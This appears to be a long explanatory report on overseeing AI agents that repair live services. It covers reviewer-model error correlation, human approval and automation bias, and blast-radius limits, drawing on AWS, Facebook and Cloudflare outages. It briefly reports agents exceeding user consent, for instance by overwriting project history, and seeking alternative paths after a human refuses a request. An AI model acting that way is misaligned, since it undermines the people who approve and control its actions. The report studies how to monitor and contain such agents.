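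An outage at AWS shows how much damage this can do even without AI. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains the service's DNS records. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan listing which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so if one fails the others can continue.

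Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place. That night, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The delayed Enactor then overwrote that newer plan with its old one, because its check was out of date. The second Enactor had begun deleting plans that were many generations old, and it deleted the old plan that had just gone live.

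This removed every address for the service in the region and left the records in a state that the software could not repair, so engineers had to repair them. DynamoDB was unavailable to new connections for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon.

The check tested the right condition, but too early. Comparing the plans' ages in the same step as the write would probably have prevented the outage, because an older plan could then never replace a newer one. AWS turned off the software worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

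AI agents can lengthen the gap between check and use, because a model may reason for minutes after reading a measurement, and waiting for approval adds more time. At the shop, the standby could have enough room when the agent asks for approval and too little when an engineer grants it. The capacity check therefore has to run again immediately before the traffic moves. Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by merging the check and the action into one tool, monitoring for changes, or rewording the agent's instructions. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these measures together reduced the share of agent runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% in a test with 66 tasks.

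The same AWS event included an automatic failover much like the shop's move. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, test whether each server is healthy. New servers had entered service before their network settings arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed the test. In response, the software took whole groups of servers out of use. This left too little capacity for some customers, and connections failed until engineers turned off the automatic failover. The live measurement was misleading, and no check on the remaining capacity stopped the software from removing the servers.

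Checks can also block legitimate users. During the outage, customers could not open support cases because a system that supplies account data returned invalid answers, and the support site locked them out. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed, but had not planned for it to return wrong answers. A company designing a gate for an agent has to decide what the gate does when its data source fails and when the data is wrong. The safer choice depends on the action. Blocking a deletion when the data is doubtful does little harm, but blocking an urgent rollback can prolong an outage.

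### When the check itself is broken: Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. Facebook (2021) said its systems audit such commands to prevent mistakes like this, but a bug in the audit tool kept it from stopping the command.

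A second automatic rule made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their addresses to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, because this normally means their own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, they all stopped announcing their addresses at once, although the servers still worked. The rule is sensible when one location loses its connection, but it makes DNS unreachable when every location does. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the tools that engineers would have used to investigate.

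The exact command, audit tool and bug remain unknown, and the company declined to add to its account, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool lacked a rule for this command or had one that malfunctioned.

Even so, a gate for agents that allows any request described as read-only would have let this command through, because its purpose was only to measure something. Limiting the Probe to specific commands known to be harmless, as AOI does, is safer than relying on the stated intention. The case is also a reason not to depend on a single gate. Google requires that its infrastructure tools be incapable of taking down production on their own, whoever calls them, so that a faulty check higher up doesn't remove the last protection. Companies can also test their gates by regularly submitting harmful requests in a test system and confirming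 that the gates reject them.

### A second model as reviewer

A second language model might catch some problems that fixed rules miss because no engineer anticipated them. At the shop, it could flag that the runbook describes a hardware failure while the telemetry points to a new release. But two models often make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate and when they share a developer or an underlying design. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a task of picking the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. They made the same error together 7.7 times as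 often as independent reviewers would.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for an agent and its reviewer. If both are wrong 8% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the reviewer will miss 8 of every 100 mistakes the agent makes. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure becomes

0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.60

so the reviewer misses about 60 of every 100. It still catches 40, which may be worth the cost, but far fewer than its accuracy suggests.

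Adding reviewers brings little improvement. Researchers express the value of a panel as the number of independent reviewers that would provide as much information. With n reviewers and an average error correlation of ρ, this is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For the three models above, the result is 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. As a panel, they were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

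Using a reviewer model from another company doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Combining leading models with small open ones gave more independent votes, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies.

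These experiments tested judgements about text, and the correlation could be higher or lower for repairs to a live service. The reviewers also couldn't gather evidence, whereas a reviewer at the shop could query the standby's capacity. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method for spotting unreliable agreement between models. When a panel approves a claim and the risk of a shared error is high, the method sends the claim to be checked against evidence.

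In software development, Google strictly isolates the agent that writes code from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that the reviewer does not adopt the first agent's bias. Separating the agent that proposes a repair from the agent that reviews it would likewise keep the reviewer from simply accepting the first agent's reasoning, but it would not remove blind spots that both models acquired in training. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a validator that applies fixed rules and assigning one agent to look for counterevidence.

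It makes sense for the shop to run the fixed rules first. The reviewer should then be able to stop a move that passed every rule, or send it to an engineer, but not override a failed capacity check.

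## Does human approval catch wrong advice?

After a plan passes the automatic checks, an engineer may still have to approve it. This catches some wrong advice, but experiments in other fields suggest that people miss most mistakes that aren't obvious and pay less attention with each request they approve.

### What an approver needs to know

To see that moving all traffic to the standby is a mistake, the shop's engineer needs to know the system's current state, the evidence for the suspected cause, the source and age of the guidance, and the likely effect of the move. The table compares these four items with two documented examples. One is the sample approval message in Microsoft's guide to its Azure agent. The other is a setup in which AWS's agent diagnoses an incident and Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, turns the repair into a pull request, a proposed code change that a developer must approve.

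| What the approver needs | Azure sample message | AWS pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | High memory use | Not listed |
| Evidence for the cause | Nothing beyond the memory use | The agent's reasoning, and identifiers that lead back to the incident |
| Source and age of the guidance | Not shown | Not listed |
| Likely effect | 30 to 60 seconds of downtime | A description of the changed files, not of the effect on the service |

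Neither example gives the source or age of the guidance, which would be the best clue to the shop's mistake. Microsoft says its agent weighs its findings alongside past incidents and the customer's knowledge base, so an old runbook can influence a proposal without appearing in the message. AWS doesn't list the guidance among the details in its approval requests for direct changes either. Real messages may be fuller than these samples, and an engineer can read the investigation behind them, but one who has just woken up needs a reason to do so.

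An approval request can be technically complete but useless to the person reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents that work with users' files. Uninformative approval requests contributed to the problem in 31 of them, because the requests showed a command but not its effect. A command to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Similarly, the shop's engineer might see a command that sets the standby's share of traffic to 100%, but not that the standby can handle only 40%.

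When Azure's agent lacks permission for a change, it asks an engineer for consent and then for temporary access to act on their behalf. Both requests go to the same person, so the second doesn't add another opinion. Granting it also lets the agent act with the engineer's access, which Google avoids by giving agents their own identities.

### Approving steps, plans, code and policies

Azure's sample message asks for approval of a single step. A restart is easy to judge, but a long repair can involve dozens of these requests. Steps that look harmless separately can add up to a bad repair.

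An engineer can instead approve a whole plan. Google's AI Operator works this way for critical operations, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that the engineer can comment on each step of the investigation and redirect it. People seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of plans. Users are evidently reading the plans, but the figures don't prove that they find more errors in them. Most single actions are probably harmless, and someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

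*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a related design, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. This suits software development, where the changes can wait in a draft. In a live repair, the engineer would have to see all the changes before any of them ran.

In the AWS setup, automatic rules keep the code change small. Kiro may edit at most three files and may not delete files or touch certain protected ones. If the developer approves the change, it goes live. This approval is the only human decision between the alarm and the repair, so the developer has to judge the diagnosis and the choice of repair as well as the code. At the shop, a one-line change that sends all traffic to the standby could be correct code and still cause a second outage.

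The broadest kind of approval is a standing policy, which lets the agent repeat a type of action without asking. Microsoft recommends this for proposals that engineers "consistently approve" in the first weeks. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Consistent approval may therefore reflect a lack of review rather than trust. Counting how many of the approved actions worked would be a better basis for deciding whether to adopt a standing policy.

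A standing policy can also go out of date, like a runbook. If the shop had approved automatic moves to the standby while it was full-sized, the policy would have become dangerous when the company shrank the standby. Customers should also check which policy they start with, because versions of Microsoft's documentation differ. One gives Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, while another gives Review, with a global limit that also defaults to Review.

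### How often people miss a machine's mistake

There seem to be no published experiments in which researchers gave on-call engineers wrong AI advice and counted how many noticed. The AWS runbook trial had a similar setting. D'Antonio and Xie trained eight engineers to read the agent's output and told them the decisions were still theirs, but the trial measured repair times and runbook edits, not how often the engineers accepted bad advice. The evidence therefore has to come from studies of programming and medicine.

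#### Programmers and testers

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a "silent" defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

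Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking an approver "Are you sure?" would have revealed little. When a defect made the checks fail, participants readily noticed that something was wrong.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

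The shop's traffic move would be a silent defect if the capacity check used an outdated figure, because every automatic check would still pass. Automatic checks are worth having, but seeing them all pass may make an approver less likely to look for problems they don't cover.

Anthropic tested a simpler task on a larger group, hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six commands that the classifier had let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

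Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, and an engineer responsible for a payment service would presumably be more careful. But these commands were obviously dangerous, whereas advice from a stale runbook usually looks reasonable.

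#### Nurses and medical students

J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at Chime, argues that bad AI predictions harm people's performance much more than good ones help it. Beth Adele Long, an incident response consultant, repeats the point in the discussion *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026). Long doesn't name the research behind it, but the description matches a 2025 experiment with nurses by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods.

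*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. A good rating was high for patients who went on to have an emergency and low for the others. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, and with both.

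Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that they no longer distinguished the two at all, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies. The nurses had found some of the cases with misleading predictions easy without AI.

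This doesn't mean that the AI does more harm than good overall. Suppose every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst. Taking the middle of each range, a good prediction adds 60% and a bad one costs 108%, so AI would improve the average as long as fewer than 36% of the predictions were bad:

60 / (60 + 108) ≈ 0.36

That fits Google's finding that AI hypotheses shortened incidents on average. But Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that an average can hide rare, severe failures. A company could resolve most incidents slightly faster and still suffer one outage that costs more than the faster fixes saved.

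*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations.

The exact percentages from these studies won't carry over to incident response, but the general pattern probably will, since it appears in people with quite different training. Most of the participants were students, and the nurses worked on historical cases, so they couldn't measure the patient again. An on-call engineer often knows the service well and can query it, but may also have to decide in the middle of the night while customers can't pay, which none of the participants had to do.

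### Why people approve bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people may overlook signs of an error or assume that the machine's judgement is better than theirs. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI's predictions changed how the nurses in their study thought about the patients. They don't think the nurses were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI. If they are right, telling engineers to try harder won't be enough to prevent the bias.

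Habituation is a separate problem that grows with the number of requests. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect over several months in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

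Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If that code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments. The study shows that scrutiny declined, but it doesn't establish whether more bad code got through.

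A more accurate agent may make habituation worse. AWS says customers and partners reported 94% accuracy on root causes during its agent's trial period. At that rate, an engineer would see about 16 correct diagnoses for each wrong one, and each correct one makes the next check seem less necessary. Dissanayake and colleagues quote one regular AI user who said they stopped examining a system's work "once I know it is doing a good job".

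Time pressure adds to both problems. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave up reviewing information because they were tired, rushed or had too much to read. Long finds that an AI system's "wall of text" takes much more effort to evaluate during an incident than a short remark from a colleague. Engineers know which colleagues understand the system and which are often wrong, and weigh their claims accordingly, but they have no comparable sense of when to trust an AI system.

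A careful engineer can also miss wrong advice by checking it against the same source the agent used. In the team that D'Antonio and Xie studied, every automatic alarm ticket links to a runbook page, and the agent searches the same runbooks. An engineer at such a company who wants to verify the shop's traffic move would naturally open the linked page. It contains the instruction to move all traffic, so the advice seems confirmed.

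Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. The shop's agent might propose moving half the traffic, which would still exceed the standby's capacity by 1,000 requests a second. A tired engineer could mistake the smaller move for a safe compromise.

### Would a second approver help?

A second approver, like the one Amazon required during its code safety reset, gives the company another chance to notice a mistake. As with two reviewer models, the benefit depends on whether both miss the same things. If each catches a share *p* of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch

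1 − (1 − p)²

With the 39% from the programming experiment, two reviewers would catch 63%. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's test, they would catch only 25%.

These figures are optimistic because some mistakes are hard for everyone, and a second reviewer helps less with those. In the programming experiment, participants fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% at another. By the same formula, a second reviewer would raise the first rate to 94% but the second only to 15%.

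The formula also assumes that both people do a full review, but each may rely on the other, and both may read the same runbook. A second approver is more useful if they check something different from the first. One engineer could check whether the evidence supports the diagnosis while the other looks up the standby's capacity. None of these studies compared one approver with two, so this is a reasonable guess.

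Yu and colleagues suggest using second reviewers selectively. Companies could flag long runs of approvals by one person and have a colleague inspect some of them. They could also rotate reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of an agent's work.

### Losing practice

Approval also depends on skills that engineers acquire by repairing systems themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work that gives operators practice and leaves them responsible for the abnormal situations it can't handle. Operators therefore need more skill and training than before, even though they get less experience on the job.

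Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies this to incident response. Routine incidents are a fairly safe way for engineers to learn how their systems behave. If AI resolves those incidents, Kalache expects the average repair time to fall but the repair time for complex incidents to "shoot up", because the engineers who take over will no longer know their systems well enough. Kalache offers no measurements to support this prediction. The argument applies even if the AI works well, because the better it handles routine faults, the less practice engineers get.

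Engineers who lose practice could get worse at judging which actions to approve, as well as at emergency repair. An engineer who has moved traffic by hand several times would probably ask how much the standby can take, but a colleague who has only ever approved such moves might not think to ask. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more broadly that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

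Kalache's remedy is simulation, which Bainbridge also recommended, along with regular hands-on control. Pilots rarely experience an engine failure in flight, so they rehearse it. Under US rules, airline captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months. Kalache also cites TransAsia Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Since airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures, the accident also shows that training doesn't guarantee the right response. Kalache's employer, Rootly, helped develop a simulator for software incidents, so it has an interest in this remedy.

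Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google, by contrast, call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when they can't keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to become architects of AI safety who set limits for agents and curate the data used to test them. For software development, they similarly argue that if AI multiplies the amount of code by four or more, line-by-line review will lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping, so people should review designs, intentions and policies instead.

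The argument about volume is convincing, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger decisions. An engineer who writes a good capacity rule also protects the shop in every later incident, including those at night. But Google's system still depends on the older skills, because AI Operator hands the case to an engineer when it can't find the cause or the incident falls outside its safe limits. The engineer gets its full investigation history, which helps, but still has to recognise where the investigation went wrong.

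The test data also depends on human judgement. After an incident, Google's system suggests which repairs the engineers applied, and they accept, modify or reject each suggestion. Google then uses their answers as verified examples for evaluating its agents. If engineers accept these suggestions as reflexively as other people accept permission requests, wrong suggestions could enter the data Google uses to find its agents' mistakes.

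Google is right that engineers don't need to restart every failed program by hand to stay in practice, but as Kalache argues, somebody must be able to take over in an unfamiliar outage. A company can automate routine repairs and schedule practice for rare ones, as long as it treats that practice as part of the work of automation.

### Which remedies hold up?

#### Showing contrary evidence

In the nurse experiment, seeing evidence against the AI's prediction barely helped participants catch its mistakes. Every case included the patient's vital signs and test results, and in some conditions the AI also highlighted the relevant data. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when this material didn't support the AI's prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else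 away".

A better layout doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster, but they also felt more confident without being meaningfully more accurate, which is a drawback in an approver.

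Some diagnostic tools already display conflicting evidence. *JustDiag!* (2026) presents a system that shows alternative causes and its own uncertainty along with the diagnosis, and warns that engineers may still trust a wrong answer too much. The order and prominence of the evidence may matter more than the amount. The shop's tool could open with "This runbook is for hardware failures. No hardware fault found" and then show the recommendation. The programming experiment indirectly supports this, since people responded well to an explicit failure but poorly to a problem they had to find themselves.

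The effect of a warning may wear off quickly, though. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a warning has to accompany the faulty proposal. A general reminder at the start of a shift would probably help little.

#### Requiring an independent check

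Approvers could also be required to look up one fact themselves before the Approve button works. The shop might ask, "How many requests a second can the standby handle now?" and require a figure from live monitoring. Unlike a confirmation box, this question has a wrong answer, and an engineer who looks up the right one will see the problem. The question no longer helps if the tool fills in the figure from the runbook.

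Evidence for this is indirect. Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair itself. But participants who fixed one defect and missed another also reported checking more thoroughly on the one they fixed. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect, so asking approvers what they checked would be more informative than asking how sure they are.

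Such checks take time during an outage, so a company can't demand one for every restart. They make the most sense for actions that could turn a partial failure into a complete one.

#### Asking only about risky actions

Fewer requests should leave people with more attention for each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that screens the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Other actions go through a fast filter that blocks when in doubt, and a slower model re-examines whatever the filter flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

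In tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

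At the shop, this kind of mistake could mean classifying "Get checkout working again" as consent to move the traffic. That early classifier also didn't receive the results of the agent's queries, a restriction that protects it from hidden instructions in those results. It would therefore have lacked the standby's capacity figure even if the agent had just looked it up. A classifier can take over many routine approvals, but it doesn't replace a check on the live system.

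Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Those testers were clicking through a stream of requests, while Anthropic is recommending careful review of a few important ones. Its figures don't measure how well careful review works.

Companies can measure how often their engineers catch wrong advice. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, poorly and in between. A company could run simulated incidents, some with an outdated runbook, and record the share of bad plans that its engineers reject. That share would be a better measure than its approval records, because in a simulation the company knows which plans were wrong.

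## How can the damage from a wrong action be limited?

An action can pass every automatic check, get an engineer's approval and still be wrong. A company can then only limit its blast radius, the share of users, machines or data that the action can harm. Brooker (2022) explains that releasing software to a few machines or customers at a time doesn't make a fault less likely, but means fewer people suffer from it. Such limits matter more when agents act, because an AI system's mistakes can spread further and faster than a human operator's, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn.

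### Amazon's S3 outage, February 2017

S3 is AWS's storage service, and many other AWS services depend on it. On 28 February 2017, S3's billing system was running slowly in the Northern Virginia region, and an engineer followed an established runbook to investigate. One step was a command to remove a small number of servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered one of the command's inputs incorrectly, and it removed more servers than intended.

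Those servers supported two other parts of S3: the index, which records where every object is stored, and the system that allocates space for new objects. Both needed a full restart, and S3 couldn't serve requests in the meantime. AWS had not fully restarted either one in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time, so the restart took longer than expected. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 a.m., and S3 was not working normally again until 1:54 p.m.

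The engineer had the right permissions, and removing servers was a routine operation that S3 was designed to survive. A check on identity or on the runbook's age would have found nothing wrong. AWS therefore changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum required capacity. The tool would now reject the same command, whether the wrong number came from an engineer's typing error or from an AI agent.

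### Caps, rate limits and circuit breakers

A rate limit, like the one in the slower S3 tool, gives people time to notice a mistake. The harm is roughly the speed of the change times how long it takes someone to stop it.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A new cleanup task was supposed to delete only the blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. Because of a bug, it requested the list of all 4,306 blocks and began deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 blocks were offline, a rate of about 22 a minute. If the task had deleted everything at once, every customer of this service would have lost their connection. At two a minute, only 100 blocks would have gone offline in the same 50 minutes, although engineers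 might have taken longer to notice.

A circuit breaker stops a process automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, so it works even if nobody has noticed the problem. Cloudflare plans one that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. A breaker set to trip at 50 deletions would have stopped the cleanup task in just over two minutes. Google requires rate limits and circuit breakers specifically for agents, partly because an agent can get stuck in a loop and repeat an action indefinitely.

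Actions that each stay within a cap can accidentally add up to a harmful change. Suppose the shop lets an agent move at most 10% of traffic at a time. Five such moves, whether by one agent or five, would shift 50%, which is more than the standby can take. The shop therefore needs a cap on the total across all agents and engineers. Google's control service enforces its rate limits globally, regardless of who makes the request. The two systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit that can change a service are also limited to restricted sets of actions.

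These limits can also slow down a good repair. If the shop allowed only 5% of traffic to move every ten minutes, moving all of it out of a failing region would take more than three hours. Engineers need a way to raise the limit that the agent can't use.

### Cells

A company can also divide its service into cells so that a fault affects fewer customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares these cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Each cell is a complete copy of the service that handles its own group of customers and shares no data with the other cells. A thin routing layer sends each request to the right cell, for example by customer number. If customers are divided equally, a fault confined to one cell affects 10% of them with ten cells and 2% with 50. This doesn't necessarily require more hardware, because a company can divide its existing servers into groups.

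Cells also make capacity easier to measure. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) recommends giving cells a fixed maximum size, small enough that engineers can load a test cell until it breaks and so learn the safe limit. If the shop used cells that each handled 1,000 requests a second, its engineers would see that the standby had four cells and the service needed ten.

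The 1/N figure holds only if the fault stays in one cell. The routing layer and the software that creates and removes cells serve all of them, so a mistake in either can affect everyone. An agent with permission to change every cell can repeat the same bad repair in each. To get the benefit of separate cells, the company has to restrict the agent to one cell at a time and make it wait for results before continuing.

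AWS's *Should a Single-AZ cell fail over if an AZ becomes unavailable?* adds that cells mainly limit the damage from overloads and faulty releases. They were not meant to handle the failure of something they all depend on, or to take over one another's traffic. S3's engineers had split parts of the service into cells before the 2017 outage and had planned to divide the index into smaller parts later that year. They brought that work forward after the outage.

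### How many requests does a canary need?

A canary is a small part of a system on which engineers try a change before extending it. Google's *Canarying Releases* treats this as an experiment, with the rest of the system as the control. If a change that makes 20% of requests fail reaches only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. This protects users, but such a small increase can be hard to notice among other errors, so engineers need to measure the canary and the control separately.

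If a fault makes each request fail with probability *p*, a canary of *n* requests shows at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a canary needs to receive about 3/p requests, where p is the fraction of requests the fault hits. A fault that hits one request in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 requests. A canary with 5% of the shop's traffic receives 500 requests a second, so it would take about six seconds to receive that many. A fault that hits one request in 100,000 would take about ten minutes.

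These times are short because the formula assumes that the fault is present from the first request and equally likely to affect each one. The shop's memory leak causes no failures until the memory fills up, so no number of requests in the first minute would reveal it. Brooker notes that gradual release depends on a hidden assumption that problems will become visible soon enough to be caught during the pause between steps. Some faults also affect only one type of request, which a small canary may never receive. Google notes that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour can miss them.

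*Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide in the documentation for the release tool Spinnaker, recommends comparing the canary with an equally large group that runs the old version and started at the same time, because newly started servers behave differently from ones that have been running for days. It also recommends at least 50 measurements of each quantity. At one measurement a minute, that takes 50 minutes, which few companies can spare during an outage.

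### Why bad repairs are harder to detect during an incident

The 3,000-request figure also holds only if nothing else is failing, so that a single error is a warning. During an incident, many requests are already failing. If 20% are, a canary of 3,000 requests will show about 600 failures, and that number typically varies by 22 in either direction by chance. A bad repair that causes one more failure per 1,000 requests adds only three, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

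For the added failures to reach twice the usual random variation, the canary needs 640,000 requests:

0.001 × 640,000 = 640, and 2 × √(640,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 640

At 500 requests a second, the six seconds become 21 minutes. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the 20% stays constant, and error rates can change from minute to minute during an incident. If the repair had a large effect, such as doubling the error rate, engineers would still notice within seconds.

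Old errors can also distort the comparison. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged by the number of errors in the past hour. That hour includes errors from before the canary started, so a good change can look bad. In an incident, the preceding hour is usually full of errors, so engineers should count only those that happened after the repair.

### The standby's blind spot

If the shop tries moving 5% of its traffic to the standby, those customers can pay quickly while customers in the main region are still waiting. All the measurements look good, so an automatic comparison would favor extending the move.

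| Traffic moved | Requests per second on the standby | Share of its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 50% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 100% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 200% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 250% |

The overload depends on total traffic, not on anything in an individual request, so a longer test at 5% would not reveal it. Doubling the share at each step doesn't help much either, because the steps of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% all stay within capacity, and the next step, 80%, sends the standby twice what it can handle.

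The shop could spot the problem at the first step by measuring the load on the standby's servers. They use 12.5% of their capacity for 5% of the traffic, which implies 250% for all of it. This projection assumes that load grows in proportion to traffic. Servers often slow down before they reach their limit, so the shop should take smaller steps as it gets closer. Server load gives the earliest warning when an agent moves traffic, although Google generally advises against judging a canary by processor use because a rise doesn't necessarily affect users. That advice is sensible for a new release. A capacity check before the move would catch the same problem if its figure is current.

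The shop would also have to watch the standby's memory use, because the standby runs the same leaking release and could fail an hour after a move that seemed successful.

### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Canaries can limit the damage from a change only if the change goes through them. Cloudflare released software in stages, but it sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds.

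Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated traffic. The software that reads this file could handle up to 200 entries of a certain type and normally received about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed. Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes and distributed it to every machine.

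Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time. This didn't contain the damage, because even a partly updated database could produce a bad file that went everywhere. It made the diagnosis harder, because each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering. The team suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. An agent that tried a repair just before a good file went out might well have concluded that the repair had worked. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

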